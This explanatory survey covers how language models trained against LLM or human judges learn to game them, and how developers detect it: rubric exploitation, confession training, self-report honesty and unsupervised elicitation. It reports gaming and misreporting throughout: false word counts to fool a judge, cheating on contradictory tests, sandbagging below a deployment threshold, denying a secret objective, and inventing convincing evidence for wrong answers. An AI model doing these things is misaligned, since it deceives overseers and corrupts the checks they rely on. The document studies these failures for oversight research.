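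Rubrics can show which criteria the model is gaming. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. In each field, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

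GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as *reference judges*, which evaluated the training but never supplied the reward. They graded the same responses as the training judge against the same rubrics, so any difference in scores had to come from the judging.

The researchers also measured how much of the model's apparent progress was false. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check:

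exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference judges reject the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is cautious because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one reference judge accepts it.

| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
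|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference judges, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with reference judges, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False credits, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| False credits, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The first four rows describe the judges before training, and false credits are counted as a share of all criteria. The untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so at a rate of 10.3%, false credits were a large share of the credits it received. This helps explain why the exploitation rate was already 39% at the first check.

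Training with the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 midway through training, then slipped to 0.36 while the weak judge's score kept climbing. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. When trained with the stronger judge, the model reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

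A high exploitation rate late in training is partly expected, because few new credits can be genuine once the model has stopped improving. The measure also counts a criterion as newly credited if the judge credited it earlier, dropped it and then credited it again, which can happen by chance. The rate is best read alongside the reference score, to see whether real progress has stopped.

"Weak" here means inaccurate at grading, since GPT-4o-mini was not clearly less capable than the seven-billion-parameter model it judged. The researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The rubrics came from a collection generated automatically from reference responses, so the criteria reflected some knowledge of good answers. Neither field tests instruction following, but the judge has the same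 task of deciding whether a response meets a criterion.

The reference judges also make mistakes. Measured against expert verdicts on separate medical and science responses, each had an F1 score of about 0.80, averaged over met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.75.

### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues used models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. Three mistakes accounted for about a third each, and a lease summary can illustrate them:

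- **Accepting part of a criterion.** The criterion asks for the rent and its increase after a year, and the summary gives only the rent.
- **Filling in what is missing.** The criterion asks the summary to state that the landlord can end the lease early. The summary only advises the partner to have a second location in mind, and the judge infers the rest.
- **Matching the topic instead of the claim.** The criterion asks for six months' notice, and the summary mentions that notice periods apply.

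The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. In 33% of all cases, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. Splitting such criteria in two before training is an easy fix.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three leading models as reference judges at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how closely the model's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric:

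1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten responses to each request.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives these responses with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same responses.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

Suppose the typical probability of each token is 60% with the rubric and 45% without it. The gap is log(0.45/0.60), or about −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 55%, the gap shrinks to about −0.09. The model has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

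This works because the model could already meet most of the criteria when it saw them. When shown the rubric, even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science with the reference judges, higher than any trained model scored without the rubric. Responses written with the rubric are therefore a good target. The researchers checked their quality in the two weak-judge runs, and it stayed good throughout training.

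In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it gave no indication that training should stop. But the practical difference was modest. Across three model sizes in the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the reference score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

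The signal may be less useful for instruction following. A medical rubric lists facts that the question doesn't mention, but a rubric for an instruction mostly repeats what the user asked. Showing it to the model may change the response little, so the gap may be small from the start. The signal also can't detect a requirement missing from the rubric, because its target is the response the model writes when shown that rubric.

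### When the rubric leaves something out

A model can also game a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the original model with the one trained using the stronger judge in medicine. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they rated the responses without rubrics.

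| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts, warnings and formatting, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way the answer could go wrong. During training, the model's responses nearly tripled in length and made more claims, including more false ones.

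A stronger judge reduced the damage. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the stronger judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The trained model still ended up below the original because the stronger judge couldn't penalise padding or false claims that no criterion covered.

Two details make it less certain that the trained model got worse. Judges rating without rubrics were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which counts against the trained model. The model also improved on HealthBench. A doctor who wants every relevant point might well prefer its answers, though a patient might not.

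Rubrics for instructions may be less lopsided, because users often set limits and prohibitions. The 150-word limit in the lease request would stop the model from adding every clause it can find. Without it, a rubric listing ten facts to include would reward a summary nearly as long as the lease.

### Planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a certain feature. This let the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately. The 27-billion-parameter judge was much larger than the four-billion-parameter model in training, so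 the experiment tests a biased judge rather than a weak one.

One of their two datasets, VerInstruct, is about following instructions. After training on it, the models took IFBench, whose rules a program checks.

| Bonus for | Gaming began at step | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | 31.7% |
| Nothing | | 33.3% |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3% |
| A certain format | 301 | 27.3% |
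| Praising its own answer | 478 | 23.7% |
| Phrases of blessing | never | not reported |

All three models that gamed the bonus followed instructions less well after training than before. Their IFBench scores fell by 4 to 8 points, or roughly 13 to 24 of the benchmark's 300 prompts, so the drops are unlikely to be just noise. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a model as judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

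Gaming began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. Early in training, successful responses contained the favoured words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, and self-praise clearly less often. Rewarding good work therefore also made the words more frequent, until the bonus became the main cause of the increase. On the second dataset, about health, gaming began at step 68 for blessings and step 91 for words, but not until step 460 for self-praise. There were only six runs, but the order fits the exposure explanation, since training can only reinforce a trick that the model already uses.

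Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming in the training logs. It has access to the requests, responses, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps too late in one run. Monitors that read each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. A single self-praising response looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when such responses become common. Gaming occurred in all six runs, so the experiment can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

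### Dropping criteria at random

One way to slow gaming is to keep changing what the judge rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all responses to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as a tidy list of headings for "well organised", then earns a reward only some of the time, while a response that is better in many ways does well whichever criteria remain.

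The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged them during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows the largest model's best scores from Claude and its average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
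| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised scores late in training by 1 to 7 points but hardly changed the peak scores. It slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the model trained with half the criteria still lost 16 points after its peak. Stopping near the peak would have helped far more than dropout did, so dropout is mainly useful when training runs too long.

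The method adds little compute because it needs no extra calls to the judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical run did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate responses also did worse than the ordinary reward. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-duplicate left in place can still reward the same trick. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine from 50% dropout. Each setting was run only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

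Dropout works only against tricks that depend on particular criteria. If the judge marks every criterion as met whenever a response claims to have followed all the instructions, that claim will still fool the judge on the criteria that remain. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion.

### Training that misleads people

Models can also learn during training to exploit the mistakes people make as judges. In the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, students approved more of a coding model's wrong programs after the model was trained. In the study's reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an answer.

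The researchers trained the model in two ways, using a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments or one built from general chat preferences. People's approval of its answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, while accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. After training with the first, people's verdicts on all answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

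When defending a wrong answer, the original model often contradicted itself, while the trained model argued consistently, picked out supporting passages and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. In the coding task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tend to write. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

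These results involved small models from 2023 and hurried evaluators, but later work with model judges suggests the same problem. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment also gamed its judge, and did so faster when they weakened the judge further. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained against reasoning judges scored well with a much stronger judge, partly by writing adversarial responses that also did well on common benchmarks. Reference judges can therefore be wrong in the same way as the training judge.

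### A monitoring routine

A developer can combine these findings into a routine. None of the studies tested all of it together.

The test of the judge's accuracy before training should include the model's own answers to several hundred hard requests. Mistakes that appear repeatedly need fixing first, even if the judge makes rarer mistakes more consistently when the occasion arises.

**Stronger reference judges should check the training judge on fresh requests.** Every 20 to 25 training steps, the training judge and two or three reference judges from different companies should grade the same responses to requests kept out of training. The reference judges should also compare these responses with those of the original model, without seeing the rubric, since that can reveal what the rubric leaves out. Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge,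 but they could afford it because they used it only for these occasional checks.

**The developer should set a stopping rule before training.** For example, training could stop when the reference score has gone four checks without a new high while the training judge's score keeps rising. The developer would then return to the version with the highest reference score. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked around step 240, so checks every 20 steps would have ended training by about step 320. The chosen version's score will be slightly too high because chance affects which version scores highest, so that version needs a final test on new requests.

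**Have people check a sample slowly.** Experts need the source documents, enough time and no information about which version wrote a response. The sample should include responses that every judge approved, since judges can share mistakes. Sixty such responses without a single failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. (Even this covers only work that experts can check. A later section deals with models that misbehave only where the judge lacks knowledge.)

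**The fix depends on the cause.** If the reference judges reject credits under the same rubric, the developer should split or sharpen the relevant criteria, or improve the judge. If they accept the credits but prefer the original model's responses, the rubric probably needs a criterion that penalizes whatever got worse, such as padding or false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training starts, which would complement dropout. After a revision, training should restart from a version of the model that predates the gaming, because a model that already uses a trick frequently will quickly find any case the new rubric misses.

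## Asking the strong model whether it followed the instructions

A weak judge can miss a failure that the strong model has already recognised. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI agents worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, and they cheated in 467 episodes. In 454 of these (97%), the agent recognised the conflict in its written reasoning, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Models varied widely in how much they then told the user. If a model reliably reported such failures, the judge would only have to check the reports.

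Training a model to solve tasks doesn't make it report its failures reliably. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, ten runs that continued from the same saved state ended up admitting anywhere from 11% to 88% of their failures. By contrast, when the researchers tied an unrelated phrase to an explicit rule, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A developer who wants honest reports therefore has to train for them, or at least measure how honest they are after every run.

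### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward such reports. A *confession* is a separate report in which a model says whether its answer complied with its instructions, and the only thing that earns it a reward is honesty. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers the user's request and gets a reward for the answer in the usual way.
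2. A system message asks the model for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the confession. Admitting a failure can't change the reward for the answer.

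The judge doesn't need to know the correct verdicts, so developers can add confessions to almost any training task.

For the lease summary, a good confession would list the unstated instruction to include whatever matters for signing, and state that the summary leaves out the rent increase in clause 14. This would point the judge to the clause to check, as a critic's objection would. The confessing model also has access to the internal activity that produced the answer, which a separate critic lacks.

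OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke rule-breaking, reward hacking, hallucination and scheming, most of them unlike its training tasks. On average, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. This rate is defined as a share of all responses, not just failures. If the model had failed on 20% of requests, it would have not confessed to 22% of its failures.

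Nearly all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was rarely being deceptive, but it is less reassuring for a weak judge, which is likely to miss the same mistakes.

False confessions, in which the model reports a failure that didn't happen, seem to have been a smaller problem. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or didn't mention the bad behaviour, even before confession training. Training slightly increased false confessions on some tests.

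### A judge that counts badly

The experiment closest to the problem of a weak judge used a less capable OpenAI model to score both the answers and the confessions. One request was for a letter in which a famous chef tries a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the stronger model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. The judge caught about half of the wrong answers at first, and fewer as training went on.

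The confessions improved even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model reported nearly 100% of its failures. In its confession for the chef's letter, it wrote that it had tried to alternate the word counts and failed. Barak and colleagues think this works because a judge that can't check a whole letter can still check one sentence once the confession identifies it.

Most instructions are harder to check than the number of words in a sentence, though. For example, confirming that a summary misrepresents a lease takes some knowledge of leases.

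### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak and colleagues don't assume that the confession judge is hard to fool. They argue that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the answer's reward model, so cheating pays. Suppose that denying the cheating would also fool the confession judge half the time. The model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts this admission more than half the time, honesty earns more. In general, honesty pays when

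P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

Blatant cheating should meet this condition because the model can present clear evidence of it, but subtle cheating may not. Suppose the model has altered how its results are measured in a way the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time. A denial then succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the judge misunderstands 5% of true explanations and marks them as inaccurate, an admission succeeds only 95% of the time, so concealment earns more reward on average. The model could also admit to a few trivial faults, which would make its report look honest and complete.

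OpenAI's researchers have said they are exploring giving the judge more computation than the model and heavily penalising any tampering that a confession leaves out. In the example, the judge discovers the omission so rarely that the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward for honesty to earn more on average. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), which studies training against detected cheating, likewise finds that the effect of rewarding honest reports depends on the size of the reward and the share of reports checked.

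When the judge can't tell a true report from a false one at all, training rewards the model for saying whatever the judge would believe. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### More honest or more thorough?

GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well without being trained to. Barak and colleagues compared its confessions before and after a newer version of the confession training. The main change was that the model more often reported failing to follow an instruction instead of reporting that it was unsure.

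This could mean that the model became more thorough rather than more honest. In the tests, it had reasons to misbehave but not much reason to lie about it afterwards. When the researchers examined the errors, they found no deliberate omissions before or after training. A more thorough report still helps a weak judge, but we can't infer much from the improvement about a model that has a reason to hide something.

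Running the word-count experiment without the confession reward would help settle this. OpenAI's researchers expect that the confessions would not improve without that reward. A sceptic might expect some improvement anyway, because a model that often uses a trick may become better at recognising it.

The training also made confessions worse on one test. The model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Confessions may therefore reveal what a model did more reliably than why it did it.

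An independent replication used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a 4-billion-parameter model judging its answers. The Qwen model's confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, and they stayed honest when the system prompt mentioned a demanding reviewer. But when the system prompt included an instruction to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, only about 3% of the confessions about failed answers were honest.

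The replication provides little evidence about weak judges, because a word-counting program scored the confessions. The model also never discovered the trick of writing false word counts, so the prompt had to ask for a count after each sentence. In a related test, models without confession training made far fewer false reports when the prompt told them to number every word before reporting. Most of their false reports had been wrong because the models hadn't checked, so giving a model time and tools to check its answer before it confesses may make its confessions more accurate.

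Confessions can complement reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and they still worked when the model wrote none. However, Barak and colleagues warn that a fixed confession format may not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read the confession was worse at detecting influences on the model's behaviour than one that read the chain of thought.

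Asking for the self-report separately from the answer may also matter. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report prompted alongside the answer, without special training, and found that the report largely repeated the answer's account.

### Training on known mistakes

A developer can also train self-reports on mistakes that anyone can recognise and hope that the honesty carries over. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) used two versions of each of 385 school-level questions. GPT-4.1 answered correctly and confirmed that its answer was true in one version, and answered wrongly and admitted it in the other.

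They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in the system prompt and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, a user wanted flights for several visitors, and the secret objective was to book only American Airlines, although its flights were much more expensive. When asked directly afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret objective. Using the trained model's answers to detect secret objectives gave an F1 score of 0.98, and the model falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of runs.

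A weak overseer could supply this training data, since it requires only simple questions with known answers. But the secret objective was written in the model's prompt, so the model didn't have to work out what it had done wrong. The trained model also admitted to having the objective whether or not it had achieved it. Li, Phuong and Tan conclude that their method reveals what a model was told to do, but a developer checking instruction following needs to know what the model did.

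The training also seems to need cases where the model would otherwise lie. Training only on the admissions, and not on the wrong answers, reportedly had almost no effect, because the model already answered such follow-up questions honestly. In related experiments at Anthropic, training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings. A special format reserved for honest statements, somewhat like a confession, worked no better than training the model's ordinary answers to be honest.

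*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights added to the model. The developer switches these weights off while the model answers, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

Some trained behaviour may be hard for a model to report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to leave five common ingredients, such as butter and garlic, out of its recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would avoid, the average number of the five that it named fell from 0.48 before training to 0.16 or 0.07 after, depending on the training method. When asked which ingredients it would use, the model predicted its own recipes fairly well. A confession may similarly depend on how the developer phrases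 the request.

False confessions can be common in some models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Suppose a model admits every real failure but also falsely confesses 17.5% of the time when it has followed the instructions. If 50 of 1,000 responses are failures, about three quarters of its confessions will be false, and the judge will have to tell them from the true ones.

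### Labels without a judge

In *unsupervised elicitation*, the strong model labels the training examples instead of the weak judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) presents a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together.

Each example is a claim to label true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful than response B." ICM scores a whole set of labels:

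score = *α* × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express one concept. *α* sets the sum's weight. With four labels and an *α* of 50, the first term is about −21 if the model gives each label a 90% chance and about −102 if it gives each a 60% chance, so the search favors the more predictable labels.

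Predictability alone isn't enough, because labelling everything "true" is very predictable. The contradiction count prevents this: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and have the pretrained model label it, with the examples labelled so far as context.
3. Where labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
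4. Keep the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, usually reject the label, and do so more often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes revisiting old labels, and then fine-tune the model on the finished set.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on different labels.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
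| Common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Chat preferences | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On chat preferences, the model trained on its own labels did better than the one trained on people's choices. The human training labels were fairly noisy because each comparison had only one person's choice, while the test used the majority choice of four people.

The researchers also had the pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 comparisons, using a faster version of ICM. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant on maths, code and instruction-following tasks. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 rated this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with production-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores measure general quality, so they don't show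 how faithfully the assistant followed instructions.

### How well the method holds up

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM on chat preferences with the original code and settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct labels to compare against wouldn't know when to stop the search.

They also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. One uses the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next and removes contradictions. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting the model without examples and prompting it with many correctly labelled ones. So almost any reasonable method may be enough to elicit good performance on these tasks. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy by about 10 more points with correct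 labels, but by less or not at all with the simple methods. They didn't test ICM at that size.

One of the original experiments also used the true labels. For questions about common misconceptions, the contradiction check used them to decide which answers had to share a label. If the model gave one answer a label with high confidence, the check could then determine the labels of the others.

### Finding the wrong concept

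A set of labels can be perfectly consistent and still reflect a concept other than the intended one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing. The method can bring out a concept only if it is already prominent in the model.

A model asked to judge instruction following could easily judge by a more prominent concept instead. If it represents polish more strongly than faithfulness, it could consistently prefer the better-written lease summary, even when that summary leaves out the rent. The labels would still fit together well, so the error wouldn't show in the score.

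*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested several methods under such conditions, replacing ICM with one of the simple methods to save compute. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

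In another of their tests, most methods struggled to recognise malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. A developer's examples would be similarly lopsided, because strong models meet most criteria. In a further test, the methods were about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on maths, so high confidence wouldn't show that an instruction was clear.

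*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues theoretically that consistency can help because the pretrained model acts as a prior that favours simple explanations of the data. The supervision then comes from pretraining, so it can carry over the model's misconceptions. The AI agents in Anthropic's automated study relied partly on similar signals from the strong model, which have the same weakness.

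### What the weak overseer still has to do

Each method leaves the weak overseer with a different job.

| Method | What the overseer must do | Failures that can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions | Recognise true admissions and catch enough false denials | Ones the model hasn't noticed or the judge can't understand |
| Training on known mistakes | Supply questions with known answers, including cases where the model would otherwise lie | Ones unlike the training examples |
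| Unsupervised elicitation | Describe the concept, define contradictions and check that the model found the right concept | Ones hidden by a more prominent concept |

Confessions best suit a judge who can check a specific claim but wouldn't have found the problem alone. Unsupervised elicitation suits a judge whose verdicts are too poor to train on, but someone still has to find out which concept the model's labels express. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggest that people write the principles and then use methods such as critiques to check how the model interprets them.

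An overseer who relies on confessions also has to check some of the answers for which the model reported no failure. Suppose a property lawyer checks only the lease summaries that the model reported as incomplete. The lawyer will learn how many of those confessions are false, but not how many incomplete summaries the model reported as complete. To estimate that number, the lawyer has to compare a random sample of the summaries without a confession against the leases.

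## Testing the model where the weak judge cannot check

Reference judges can show whether a model is gaming criteria that the judges can assess, and a lawyer can check a sample of lease summaries. But neither can show how the model behaves on work that nobody can check, such as a million lines of code. Researchers therefore test the model on work that they can check but the weak judge cannot.

### Sandwiching

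*Sandwiching* places the model between two groups of people. The model is more capable at the task than the non-experts who supervise it, but less capable than the experts who check the result. Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022 as a way to measure progress on scalable oversight. For lease summaries, it could work like this:

1. People without legal training judge the model's summaries, with whatever help the method allows, such as another model's critiques.
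2. The developer trains the model on their verdicts alone.
3. Property lawyers read the leases and decide whether the trained model's summaries do what the users asked.
4. The lawyers also judge summaries from the untrained model and from a model trained on lawyers' verdicts.

If the non-experts' approval rises much more than the lawyers', the model has partly learned to please its judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with hurried students as the non-experts and a full set of hidden tests in place of the experts.

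The lawyers who do the final check have to stay out of the first two steps. If a developer tries ten training methods and keeps the one the lawyers like best, the lawyers have helped to supervise the model. Nobody could choose a method this way for work that even the lawyers can't check.

Sandwiching uses real people, so the judges make human mistakes. But it is slow and expensive, and it needs experts who are still better than the model. As models improve, fewer tasks have such experts. For the other tasks, the ground truth has to come from another source, such as a program or a later event that settles the question.

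### Training on easy requests and testing on hard ones

A developer can also avoid the judge's mistakes by training only on requests the judge can check reliably. For example, the developer might train the model on summaries of two-page leases, which the judge can assess, and then test it on 40-page ones. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* is success on the harder requests after training on the easier ones.

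*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The models saw solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. The researchers also trained an evaluator on the easy levels to judge each step of a solution. A seven-billion-parameter model then learned from the evaluator's scores on solutions to hard problems.

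| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitating easy solutions, then reinforcement learning with the evaluator on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The last model did best overall, although its training included no solutions to hard problems. Most of its improvement was on easy problems. On hard ones, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, or about three problems out of roughly 260. With another set of training solutions, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, or about seven problems. A different reinforcement learning algorithm lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%.

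The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and weighted each one's vote by the evaluator's score. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on harder problems. An evaluator also helped in programming, where they used one trained on introductory tasks to choose the best of 16 programs. This raised the share of interview-level tasks solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

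Correct answers to hard problems still played a small part, because the researchers used problems from all five levels to decide which version of each model to keep. A developer who can't check answers to hard problems would have to choose using easy problems alone.

Later results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that training carried over less well as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the hardest problems did better at every level than models trained on easier ones. The paper recommends including many difficult problems in training, but a weak judge is least able to label those problems.

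A low score on hard requests is difficult to interpret in instruction following, because the model may have tried to follow the instruction but lacked the ability. Comparing it with a second model, trained on expert verdicts for the hard requests, can help show whether this happened. Suppose a model trained on easy requests meets 90% of the criteria on easy requests and 70% on hard ones. If the second model meets only 72% on the hard ones, most of the drop comes from the difficulty of the requests. If it meets 88%, the first model could have done much better, but training on easy requests didn't bring out that ability.

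### A general habit of following instructions

One hopeful reply to Burns and colleagues is that developers shouldn't ask people to judge work they don't understand. A person who can't tell which of two programs is better will choose almost at random, so the choice carries hardly any information about what they want. The developer could instead train the model to follow many kinds of instructions where people can check the results, and then tell it what to do on the hard tasks.

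For this to work, the model has to learn a general rule, "do what the instruction asks". An alternative such as "do what the instruction asks unless the task is too hard for people to check" seems less natural, and nothing in the training favours the exception. The argument doesn't cover a model that already has other aims and behaves well only while it expects someone to check, and in training such a model would look the same as one that had learned the general rule.

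A more ordinary possibility is that the model learns to recognise good-sounding answers without learning to check them against the instruction. It could do well throughout training this way, because on most requests a response that follows the instruction also reads like a good answer.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, looked for this in reward models. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In each pair, a model learned to pick the response that better followed the instruction on one kind of task, then had to do the same on another. The training labels were meant to be correct, so any failure would come from what the model learned and not from a weak judge's mistakes.

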